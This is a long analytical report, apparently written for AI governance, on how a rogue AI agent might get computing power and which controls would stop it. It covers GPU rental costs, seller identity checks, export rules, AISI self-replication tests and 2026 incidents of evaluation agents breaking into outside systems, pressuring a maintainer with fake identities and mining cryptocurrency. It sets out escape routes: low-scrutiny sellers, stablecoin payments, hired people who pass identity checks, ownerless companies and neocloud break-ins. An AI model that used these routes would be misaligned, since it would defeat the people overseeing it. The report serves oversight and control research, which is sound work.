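Relays hide where an attack comes from, but they do little computing. To get computing power, an attacker can steal the password or access key to someone else's cloud account and start servers in the owner's name. The provider sees an established customer with a good payment record. The servers are as fast and reliable as any others the provider rents out, and they can include graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that run large AI models.

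A thief can use only what the stolen account allows. Cloud companies commonly limit how many GPUs a customer can start and review requests for more, so a small company's account may allow none. The bill also exposes the theft, though often too late. In February 2026 someone used a stolen Google Cloud key belonging to three developers in Mexico, whose usual bill was about $180 a month. The thief ran up $82,314 in roughly two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). The developers asked Google for relief but had not received any by early March. Most of the money went on Google's Gemini AI models rather than servers, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*.

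### Why a stolen AI key works at once

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its provider's machines and that customers use through an account. Each request includes an API key, a long string of characters that identifies the account. The provider checks the key, runs the model and charges the account. Anyone who copies the key can use the model through the same account.

A thief with a stolen key has nothing to set up. The key works with the next request and gives access to every model the account can use, running on hardware the thief could not afford. Stolen card details, by contrast, are useful only if a seller accepts them, and a router has to be infected and kept infected.

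Attackers can steal access, as happened to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents on a rented Amazon server through an app that AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, took a key stored on it and used the key for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. An AI company had given METR the credits for free.

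METR missed the theft for several reasons. Its tests normally use AI models heavily and produce many odd errors, so a surge did not stand out. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests the provider rejected for exceeding the rate limit. Nobody was paying for the usage, so no bill or budget limited it, and that kind of key could not be given a spending limit at the time. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can.

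A spending cap can stop a thief even when nobody is awake to read an alert. At the thief's average rate of spending, a $500 cap, nearly three times the Mexican developers' normal monthly bill, would have been reached in about 18 minutes, provided that Google counted the usage immediately. Caps protect large customers less well. If an organisation sets its cap at twice its normal use to allow for busy periods, a thief can use as much as the organisation normally does. A thief with many keys can also take a little from each. When a cap does stop a thief, it also stops the owner's software until somebody raises it.

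Providers can also act without a cap. Okta, which sells login security, reports that some AI companies detect stolen accounts, log the user out and remove the stored payment cards. Okta also mentions a theft that cost one organisation nearly $1 million, so detection is not always quick.

The METR key gave access only to models that were already public, and the company that ran them could still refuse individual requests or cancel the key. METR keeps its access to unreleased models, and to models without their usual safeguards, behind tighter controls. In May 2026 other attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in METR's systems. METR had received a tip that they seemed to be after money and might want access to the most advanced models. It found no evidence that they obtained any non-public data.

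### How the substitutes compare with a rented server

| What the attacker uses | Cost to the attacker | Reliability and lifetime | Can it relay traffic? | Can it run a large AI model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rented VPS | About $25 to $35 a month in the MaxiDed records | Steady; lasts until the lease ends or the host acts | Yes | No, unless it comes with enough GPUs |
| Hacked home devices | No rent, but continual work to infect new ones | Single devices drop out; a network can last for years | Yes | No |
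| Residential proxies | A subscription | Single addresses change often; the seller can replace them | Yes | No |
| Stolen cloud account | Little or nothing, since the owner gets the bill | As steady as the cloud itself, until somebody notices | Yes | Yes, if the account allows enough GPUs |
| Stolen AI key | Little or nothing | Steady; worked for two days and three weeks in the cases above | No | Only the provider's own models |

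NCSC calls relay networks low-cost but gives no prices, and an attacker's labour is hard to value. A home router is also a poor place for a control server, which needs to stay at an address the malware can find. The KV malware existed only in the router's working memory, so a power cut removed it. The operators hacked an average of just over 100 new devices a month, according to Lumen.

Adding more routers to a relay network would not make it suitable for running a large AI model. Suppose a model needed 500 gigabytes of memory and each router had 100 megabytes free. The operators would have to divide the model among 5,000 routers, and Raptor Train had far more than that. But the model produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and each piece would have to pass through every router in turn. If each step between homes took 20 milliseconds, each piece would take 100 seconds, plus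 the time the slow router chips needed for the calculations. If one household switched off its router, that would interrupt the whole chain. Scanning suits these networks much better, because each device can check its own list of addresses without waiting for the others.

A hacked personal computer with a good gaming graphics card can run a small AI model. A large model needs many fast GPUs close together, so attackers have to use stolen cloud accounts or stolen AI keys. With a stolen cloud account, they can load a copy of a model and run it without the safeguards of the company that made it. A stolen AI key only gives them access to a model that the provider runs, and they lose that access when the provider cancels the key.

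## What would an AI agent have to buy to run itself, and who sells it?

An attacker who steals a cloud account or an AI key leaves the owner to pay the bill. An AI agent outside its operators' control could do the same or, if it had money, rent computing power as an ordinary customer. Nobody has publicly documented an agent that supports itself this way. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, wrote in October that AI systems had already broken into other organisations' computers and broken out of their own confinement, but that a full escape was still hypothetical.

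### Agents that carry their model and agents that rent one

An agent consists of a model and a program around it. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine what the agent does next. The program sends the model a description of the task, carries out the action the model chooses, such as opening a web page, and sends back the result. The model and the program can run on different machines, and what the agent has to buy depends on where the model runs.

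A self-hosted agent runs its model on rented machines. It needs GPUs with enough memory to hold the model's weights, and a copy of the weights, which it can download if the model is open-weight and would otherwise have to steal. The agent has no account that the model's developer could close. The company that rents out the machines can switch them off, but the agent could start again from a copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

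A hosted agent pays a company to run the model. The program around the model needs so little computing power that it can run on a VPS without GPUs. Every decision passes through the model provider, which can refuse a request or close the account. The program would then keep running but couldn't decide what to do next.

How much a closed account hurts a hosted agent depends on the model. If the owner keeps the weights private, the model is available only from that owner and perhaps a few partners. Any company with enough GPUs can offer an open-weight model, so the agent may be able to get the same one from another seller. For example, Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists a small IBM model at $1 per million tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

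### What a self-hosted agent would pay

The weights have to fit in the GPUs' memory, because fetching them from a disk for each word would be far too slow. The memory they need is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Many people who run large models shrink them to 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, which makes the models somewhat less accurate.

Consider a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up:

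1.05 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 0.525 trillion bytes, or about 525 gigabytes (GB)

According to Peterson (2026), in *NVIDIA H200 Price Comparison (November 2026)*, Kimi K2.7 takes up about 594 GB, probably because its developers kept some parameters at higher precision. Peterson recommends adding 10% to 30% for working memory, which includes what the model stores about the text it has already read, for a total of 650 to 770 GB.

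Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB, which is more than enough to run the model. Eight of the older H100s, with 80 GB each, would hold the model's weights but leave only 46 GB for everything else.

An average month has 730 hours, so the rent for eight GPUs is:

8 × 730 × the hourly price of one GPU

Runpod charged $5.29 an hour for an H200 in early December 2026, so eight of them would cost $30,894 a month.

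A small model with 32 billion parameters needs much less memory, about 16 GB at 4 bits or 21 GB with generous working memory. It fits on a 24 GB card that Runpod rents out for $0.27 an hour, or $197 a month. A mid-sized model with 70 billion parameters fits on one H200 at 8 bits. Akash Network (2026), a marketplace for computing power, listed the H200 at $3.85 an hour in October.

The table compares these costs with the $35 that MaxiDed's customers typically paid for a VPS on which the company allowed abuse. The prices for Vast.ai, Amazon and Microsoft Azure come from Peterson's survey of twelve sellers.

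| What the agent rents | Price per hour | Price per month | Compared with MaxiDed's VPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VPS without a GPU | Sold by the month | $35 | 1 |
| One 24 GB GPU at Runpod, for a 32-billion-parameter model | $0.27 | $197 | 6 times |
| One H200 at Akash Network, for a 70-billion-parameter model | $3.85 | $2,811 | 80 times |
| Eight H200s at Vast.ai, for a trillion-parameter model | $30.80 | $22,484 | 640 times |
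| Eight H200s at Runpod | $42.32 | $30,894 | 880 times |
| Eight H200s at Amazon | $63.28 | $46,194 | 1,320 times |
| Eight H200s at Microsoft Azure | $84.80 | $61,904 | 1,770 times |

MaxiDed's price dates from before 2018, so inflation accounts for a little of the gap. The Vast.ai figure is probably too low, because it multiplies the median price of a single GPU by eight, and the model needs eight connected GPUs. Runpod, for example, charges $6.35 an hour for each H200 in its multi-GPU clusters, which would raise its monthly bill to $37,084.

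The GRU officers laundered about $95,000 for their whole 2016 operation, enough to rent eight H200s from Runpod for three months. To keep renting them, an agent would need a steady income on that scale or a large sum at the start. An agent that bought tokens from a hosted model could run on far less. At $1 per million tokens, 197 million tokens a month would cost as much as the cheapest GPU in the table.

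The large server could run several agents for the same rent, however. Once the weights are in memory, the GPUs can work on several tasks at once, as long as there is room for each task's working memory. Peterson gives 30 to 50 GB for each long task on a 70-billion-parameter model. If Kimi K2.7 needed about the same, the server's remaining 534 GB would be enough for 10 to 17 copies of the agent. Each would cost about $1,800 to $3,100 a month at Runpod's price, assuming the GPUs could keep up.

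Keeping 594 GB on Runpod's network storage costs about $42 a month, roughly the price of one hour on the eight GPUs. An agent that can no longer afford the GPUs could therefore leave its weights there for a long time, though something would have to restart it.

An agent that bought the server would avoid the monthly rent but would have to deal with other sellers. Peterson gives prices between about $293,000 and $450,000 for a machine with eight H200s, which draws about 10 kilowatts. At the lower price, the machine would pay for itself in 1.1 years compared with renting at $3.99 an hour per GPU. The agent would need people or a data centre to take delivery, install the machine and supply the electricity.

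### Rents are rising

All of these costs depend on GPU rental prices, which are changing quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an estimate by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that H200 rents had risen 160% since January 2026 and H100 rents 35%. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H200 at $6.88 an hour on 28 November, up 14.7% in a week. At that price, renting eight would cost about $40,200 a month.

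Peterson found a much smaller rise of only 1.9% in the average advertised price at eleven sellers between early August and early November, although Runpod and Nebius, another GPU cloud, raised theirs by 15% and 20%. The periods compared differ, and advertised prices may lag behind what customers pay when GPUs are scarce. Peterson works for Thunder Compute, a competing GPU rental company, but his price for Runpod matches the one on Runpod's own page.

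Scarcity may matter more than price. A host with empty machines has more reason to accept a customer it knows nothing about than a host with a waiting list, which can question customers and still fill its machines. MaxiDed's merchants benefited from a surplus of ordinary servers, but a buyer who needs eight linked H200s in late 2026 can't count on a surplus.

### Who rents out GPUs

The large clouds charge the most. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle charge between $7.91 and $10.85 an hour for an H200, and Google rents them only by reservation. The large clouds' limits on GPU use may also keep a new customer from starting eight H200s on the first day, even with a valid payment card.

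Newer companies that specialise in AI chips, often called neoclouds, mostly charge between $4 and $6.50. They include CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe and Runpod. Runpod charges by the second with no minimum term and advertises clusters of up to 64 GPUs that customers can start within minutes. When MaxiDed was taken down, its customers lost whatever rent they had paid in advance, but an agent that paid by the second would lose almost none. It would still have to copy 594 GB to the next machine, which takes about 80 minutes at one gigabit per second, or eight minutes at ten.

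Peer-to-peer marketplaces, such as Vast.ai and Akash Network, let owners of GPUs rent them to strangers. Peterson's price for Vast.ai is the median of six hosts that the marketplace had verified, but that verification doesn't cover customers. An owner can withdraw a machine after a complaint but, like the hosting companies that MaxiDed's merchants rented from, may know little about who was using it.

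### What the sellers ask

Small customers typically have to provide very little information to sign up. According to VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, most AI services for software developers ask for an email address and a credit card, then issue an API key without checking an identity document. VOVE ID sells identity checks and so has an interest in exaggerating how little providers check, but its description fits what hosting companies told the US Commerce Department in 2021. A hosted agent would have to pass this kind of check twice, once to rent the VPS and once to get access to the model.

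Edgevana's *Export-compliance KYC* shows what a much stricter seller asks for. Its form takes about 15 minutes and requires:

- the company's legal name, place of incorporation and registered address
- everyone who owns 25% or more of it
- the hardware it wants, the data centre where the hardware will run and what it will be used for
- a signer with the legal authority to certify the answers.

Edgevana then reviews the form and clears the customer to buy. To complete it, an agent would need a registered company and a person prepared to sign, or convincing forgeries of both. But the form suits a sale of machines better than an hourly rental, since it asks which data centre the hardware will go to. Edgevana says it asks because US export rules require it to know its customers "before high-performance compute changes hands."

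### What US export rules require

Export rules have become the main legal reason for a GPU seller to look into its customers, although their purpose is to keep advanced chips from China and other rivals of the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these rules, issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it would have introduced licences for advanced chips worldwide and controls on the weights of some AI models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally withdrew most of it, including the export category for model weights.

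In January 2026 BIS set conditions for licences to export advanced AI chips to China. VOVE ID reports that the conditions include KYC checks and controls on remote access. They apply only to companies that need such a licence.

These rules had a gap. Chinese companies could not import the best chips, but they could rent the same chips in another country and use them over the internet. BIS had advised that the export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider didn't send the user any goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

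A rule in force since 19 November 2026 partly closes the gap. BIS (2026) says it prevents companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, including those that already have the chips and later begin to serve such customers.

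The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100s or H200s. Eight H200s are about 1% of the threshold. At Runpod's price, renting 750 H200s would cost $2.9 million a month.

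An agent running one large model would be far too small to trigger the rule, and it has no headquarters, but it could still run into the checks that sellers make to comply. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects chip suppliers to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether a company from one of the listed countries owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before selling. Access through an intermediary also counts, so a data centre that serves a reseller has to consider who the reseller's customers are. The abandoned reseller duty in the general US cloud rule would have required something similar.

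It is hard to predict whether these checks will reach small customers. A cautious operator might ask every customer about ownership, because one Chinese company could own many small accounts. Another might decide that a customer with eight GPUs is too small to matter and ask only the large ones. The rule gives operators that already serve companies from the listed countries 90 days to obtain a licence, so their practices were still unsettled at the end of 2026.

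### Proposals for checks on computing power

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, urged the US government to make sure that companies renting out computing power for advanced AI identify their customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. They borrowed these know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banking. They argued that rentals can be controlled more precisely than chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and withdraw it at any time.

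Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with who develops the most powerful models. They wanted the checks to apply only above a threshold, so that other developers would not have to deal with them. The government would set the threshold with industry and adjust it over time. A self-hosted agent would probably fall below any such threshold, because running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, used a reporting threshold of 10^26 calculations for training. Eight H200s running continuously at the top speed Peterson lists would need about 100 years to perform that many.

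*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues (2024), proposed a wider role for computing providers. They would protect the AI systems on their machines, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. The paper argued that providers could do much of this without reading customers' data. Information that providers mostly have already can show whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing power the work has used. This would help a government find an unreported training run. It would be less useful against an agent, which would look like any other customer running a finished model around the clock.

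Checks aimed at agents would therefore need a much lower threshold, such as eight linked GPUs. That threshold would cover an agent running a trillion-parameter model, but also universities, start-ups and anyone else who rents a single large server. An agent running a small model on a $0.27 card would still fall below it.

### Sutskever's warning about break-ins

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, pointed to a different weakness in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* quotes his post on X saying that neoclouds have "limited cybersecurity" and that the next agents to go rogue will "try taking over a neocloud to run more copies." He urged neoclouds to greatly strengthen their security, and companies whose AI models are good at security work to help them. The quoted post does not discuss customer checks, and an agent that broke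 in would not have to pass them or pay for computing.

Sutskever gives no evidence about the neoclouds in the quotation, but tests published on 30 August support part of his claim. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes extensive testing of 25 GPU providers between April and July for SemiAnalysis, a company that researches and rates such providers. The testers used only publicly known weaknesses, some more than three years old, and found that some providers had weaknesses that exposed information about other customers, including banks, universities and AI companies. The providers either fixed the problems or confirmed in writing that they had done so.

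The providers that failed may not be typical of the market, since Nanos and colleagues do not say how many of the 25 had each weakness. They also did not test whether anyone could take over a whole provider and run models on its GPUs, which is what Sutskever feared. But their findings give providers another reason to check identities, because at a cloud that separates its customers poorly, a new customer could use the machine it rents as a starting point for breaking into the provider's other systems.

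### Cost, privacy and sellers abroad

The cost of checking customers, already an objection to the general US cloud rule, falls hardest on small sellers. It includes lost sales, since VOVE ID says many foreign users give up when a site asks for an identity document and a live selfie, unless the process is quick. Four hours on Runpod's cheapest card costs $1.08, so even an inexpensive check could use up all the revenue. Renting eight H200s costs more than $1,000 a day, which is plenty to cover a check. The objection is therefore weak for the servers a large model needs and much stronger for the cheap cards a small one can use.

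Privacy advocates' objections to the general cloud rule, such as those to the long storage of login records and copies of identity documents, apply to GPU sellers too. A GPU seller that follows Edgevana's example also asks what the customer will do with the machine, and the answer can reveal an unpublished research project or a company's plans. Heim and colleagues' approach would limit what providers learn about the work, but not what they collect about the person. The SemiAnalysis tests add to this concern, because a provider that can't keep its customers' data apart would not be a safe place to store their passports.

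Critics of the general cloud rule also warned that customers would move to sellers outside the United States. That argument is weaker for GPUs, because the November rule covers advanced chips subject to US export rules wherever they are, including in servers built abroad. The owner of a Malaysian data centre full of Nvidia chips has to take the rule into account even without any business in the United States. The general cloud rule would not have applied to an ordinary VPS seller in the same country unless it was reselling American servers.

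American authority over foreign sellers may not be secure, though. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legal powers to regulate remote access. A company challenging the rule in court could use that support against BIS. The rule also gives a foreign seller little reason to refuse a customer that rents eight GPUs and has no visible link to a listed country. A seller could advertise that it asks few questions, as some VPS hosts already do.

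## Which of these controls would stop an AI agent?

An AI agent with enough money might rent GPUs from a seller that asks few questions as easily as a person could. Whether the controls on human attackers would catch it depends partly on what agents can do. The best public evidence of those abilities comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

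### What agents can do in tests

AISI's *RepliBench* divides self-replication into four abilities: getting hold of a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. The researchers ran 20 groups of tests on seven models, simulating outside companies such as cloud providers and payment processors where possible. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tests.

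The models could navigate cloud sellers' websites, choose a server of the right size and handle cryptocurrency payments. Some also persuaded simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the simulated know-your-customer (KYC) check, which asked for a photograph and an identity document. AISI concluded that agents without human help would face significant barriers in the ordinary financial system. It also expected later models to do much better, because image generators had improved since the tests.

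AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives newer results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping access. In the report, AISI does not say whether any of the newer models passed the identity check.

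An agent's chance of replicating can be much lower than its 60% success rate on separate tests, because it has to complete every step. If it had a 60% chance at each of four steps, and one failure ended the attempt, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. A real agent could sometimes try again, but it would also face harder conditions than AISI's simplified tests. AISI had no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted, and it judged that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete several steps without anyone noticing. That judgment covers models released up to October 2025, and newer ones are more capable.

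### What agents did in 2026

In the best-documented incidents of 2026, agents reached outside systems by breaking in or deceiving people, without renting anything. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one that happened during AISI's own tests. In 122 runs, agents based on seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions outside the test, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

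In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where developers share code, according to passages from AISI's technical report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. It then used several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

GitHub's sign-up process evidently didn't stop the agent, but a person who examined its work did. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving their systems and stopped all the runs within an hour. GitHub later helped AISI remove what the agent had left on the site. One agent had posted public messages telling other agents how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A sign-up check may have to stop the first account, because several agents can share it.

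AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In some runs, faulty instructions led agents to believe the challenge had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The agents were trying to complete the challenge, and AISI describes no attempt to earn money or rent servers.

OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents the same summer. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported that month. These agents were working on tasks their operators had set, so the operators could stop them without help from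 an outside seller.

An agent at the Chinese company Alibaba may have come closer to obtaining its own computing power. SC Media's *The ROME Incident*, an opinion column by a security company executive, says that an experimental agent took over GPUs during training in March 2026 and used them to mine cryptocurrency. The column also claims, without giving a source, that the agent authorised payments for extra computing from the company's accounts. That would be a real purchase, though with the owner's money.

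### Why an agent may be easier to cut off

An agent has no passport, face or bank account of its own, so it needs forged documents or a willing person to pass a strict identity check. A human attacker who accepts the risk can use genuine documents.

An agent that runs a large model also has to pay for expensive hardware. Renting eight H200s from Runpod for a year would cost about $371,000, more than the booter vDOS's average annual revenue of about $299,000. The server could run ten or more copies of the agent, each of which could earn money, but they would need income every month to keep running, whereas a human gang can give up its servers after a bad month and start again later.

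The agent also can't act without a server to run on, whereas a gang's members can rent another server after a host shuts theirs down. If hosts shut down every running copy of the agent, it can't order a new server unless a person restarts it.

Finally, the agent may have few suppliers. If its model is available only from the developer, the agent depends on one company, which sees every request and so knows much more about what the agent is doing than a hosting provider does.

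### Why an agent may be harder to cut off

Police can't arrest an agent, and it might ignore legal warnings like the British advertisements that seemed to deter booter customers. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), UCLA law professor LoPucki described companies controlled by software as "harder to catch and impossible to punish" than those run by people. But people who knowingly help an agent can still go to prison, which might make them harder to recruit.

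An agent can also deal with many sellers at once and at any hour, so closing one account would leave the others open. A human group finds it tedious to manage dozens of short leases, and its paperwork mistakes help investigators, as the GRU officers' payments did. But for an agent with a large model, each additional running server costs about as much as the first, so spreading out is cheap only if the agent uses a small model or pays another company to run its model.

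Cryptocurrency may help an agent more than it helps a gang. Criminals usually have to cash out through an exchange, but an agent that only wants computing power can spend its coins directly with a seller that accepts them. The seller has to pay for electricity and equipment, mostly in ordinary money, so an exchange could still hinder the agent somewhat by refusing to serve the seller.

Agents could also hire people. AISI's conclusion about financial barriers applies to agents "without human enablers", and the Americans who lent their identities to overseas IT workers did so for modest sums. But a hired person who knows the customer is an AI agent might report it.

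The last argument is that an agent can steal computing power instead of renting it, which avoids sellers' checks. The incidents of 2026 support this argument better than the others, because agents did break into real systems, but they don't show that an agent could keep running on stolen computing power for long. The human thief who used METR's key kept access for three weeks, but a self-hosted agent would use enough GPUs to sharply raise the owner's bill on the first day.

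### Can a company stand in for a person?

An agent without a passport might deal with sellers through a company. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American law already allows software to run a company that has no human owner. His argument rests on the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can set most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

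1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do what a software system decides.
3. The person transfers to the company any equipment and intellectual property the system needs.
4. The person leaves, so the company has no members.

The company could still own property, make contracts and go to court. Bayern accepts that outside regulation would continue to apply to it and that a state could sue to dissolve it.

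Lawyers disagree mainly about the fourth step. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern (2019) points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that the operating agreement can change this default. New York's statute sets 180 days but also lets the agreement choose a different period.

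The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputes this in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). By Bayern's account, he argues that New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. He also expects courts to reject a result that legislators never intended. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute explicitly allows periods without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members, and sets no default deadline for finding one.

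These examples prove that a company can exist without members for a while. They are weaker support for a company that never has members again, since Bayern says that memberless companies now serve more limited purposes, such as letting lawyers form a company before its owner is known. He replies, more practically, that an agent doesn't need the fourth step, because one cooperative person could remain the only member and never interfere. That seems right, but sellers and police would then have somebody to question.

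LoPucki accepts Bayern's reading of the law and is alarmed by it. In an article also titled *Algorithmic entities*, published in the legal newspaper *Daily Journal*, he claims a consensus among legal scholars that anyone can lawfully put an algorithm in control of a company. Scherer's objections suggest that not all scholars agree. LoPucki argues that governments would struggle to control such companies because companies can move to another legal system and states compete to register them. He adds that American states can't tell who controls the companies they register. A 2021 federal law would have required most companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the United States.

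Reyes (2021) reports in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several states have changed their laws to accommodate businesses that run entirely on computer code. Bayern gives the example of Vermont, which lets an LLC use blockchain technology for all or part of its governance.

Bayern imagines a homeowner selling a house to an LLC run by a robot, and notes that the company would not have to show the seller its operating agreement. That may be true of a house sale, but a GPU seller with a form like Edgevana's asks for the company's owners and a signer with legal authority. American banks must also identify at least one individual who controls a company when it opens an account. An ownerless company would have nobody to name. It would be useful mainly with sellers that don't ask, and those sellers might also accept an individual customer without checking their identity.

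A seller could itself be an ownerless company. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), by Bayern and colleagues, describes hypothetical cloud storage and computing services that software manages without human involvement. Such a seller would have no manager to fear a fine or lawsuit, so anyone who wanted it to refuse a customer would have to go to the data centre or the owner of the chips.

In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a bill to create "non-human corporations" run by AI. According to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, the bill would require a human administrator and make the company liable for damage its AI caused. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, adds that a human promoter would have unlimited liability. But iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que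 podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that researchers at the University of Buenos Aires read the original text as allowing boards made up of AI agents. In August the governing party's leader in the Senate said the party would amend the bill to make identifiable people responsible. The Senate was still considering the bill in early October.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that the threat of prison can't deter an AI. Milei replied that legal status would let governments tax, sanction and close AI-run companies, according to tportal's *Tvrtke bez direktora, zaposlenika i vlasnika?*. His reply has some force, because a court can seize a registered company's assets, but it applies only to agents that register. Oscar Soria of the think tank The Common Initiative called the plan "irresponsible" and dangerous in Pessarini (2026), *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio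 de impunidad artificial*. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, suggested to CNA that the law should give AI agents a digital ID for dealing with people and companies. That would help sellers recognise honest agents, but an agent could still hide by not disclosing that it is one.

Experts quoted by CNA said AI agents could not yet make fully autonomous business decisions. For now, an agent's inability to earn a steady income may be a bigger obstacle than company law.

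### Payment services built for agents

Companies are building ways for agents to spend money on people's behalf. In April 2025 Visa and Mastercard each announced a service that gives an agent a substitute for the customer's card number. Visa's lets the customer set spending limits and conditions. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, the customer digitally signs a "mandate" that records what the agent may buy and can include a maximum price.

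These services make an agent easier to stop. A bank has already identified the customer, the customer can cancel the agent's permission to spend, and a limit suited to shopping would not cover $1,000 a day for GPUs. But a customer who wanted the agent to run independently could set a high limit, and then the bank or card network would have to notice the spending.

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets a program pay a website in stablecoins for each request without opening an account. The seller doesn't need to know who is paying, and any spending limit comes from the agent's wallet. The stablecoin's issuer could freeze the money, but it would first have to link the wallet to an agent it had reason to stop.

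Agents appear to be getting more access to money. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI models to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let an agent carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, instead of only reading data. AISI didn't check whether the tools did what their publishers claimed, and it didn't measure how much money agents moved.

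### The controls one by one

**Abuse desks** act on complaints, and an agent that only runs a model gives nobody a reason to complain. If it supported itself through scams or break-ins, victims would complain, and hosts would probably respond as unevenly as they do to human attackers. A suspension would harm a self-hosted agent more than a human attacker, because the agent would have to find another server with eight linked GPUs while such servers are scarce.

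**Bulletproof hosts** matter only to agents that attract complaints, so acting against these hosts would do little to stop other agents. Ordinary bulletproof servers could run the program part of a hosted agent but would struggle to run a large model. Over seven years, the bulletproof host MaxiDed had about $280,000 left after paying its suppliers, which would not have bought one machine with eight H200s at today's prices. A host like MaxiDed could resell rented GPUs instead, but only if GPU clouds were willing to sell to it.

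**Domain names** are largely optional for an agent, which needs one for a phishing page or its own shop but not to rent a server or use a model. Registrars might never deal with the agent, and if they did, they would be no better at stopping it than they are at stopping people.

**Payment** is necessary for any agent that doesn't steal its computing power. An agent's small payments are as hard to stop as a human attacker's, but large ones may be easier. A payment company might question a new customer that spends $30,000 a month, and an agent that saves up several months' rent in stablecoins holds a balance large enough to be worth freezing.

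Of these controls, **identity checks** separate agents from people most clearly, but only where a seller asks for more than an email address and a card. AISI's simulated cloud sign-ups included email and text-message codes, and signing up was in the area where models did best. All seven models failed a document check in 2025. Better image generators may have weakened that barrier since, and a hired person could also get around it.

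**GPU sellers** are a chokepoint for agents that run large models themselves. There are fewer of them than ordinary hosts. Nanos and colleagues tested 25 GPU providers, which isn't the whole market, while MaxiDed's merchants bought from 394 hosting companies. Eight-GPU servers are also in short supply, which makes it harder to find a substitute even among many sellers. Governments can pressure sellers through export rules, but the current rule targets much larger amounts of computing power and companies tied to certain countries.

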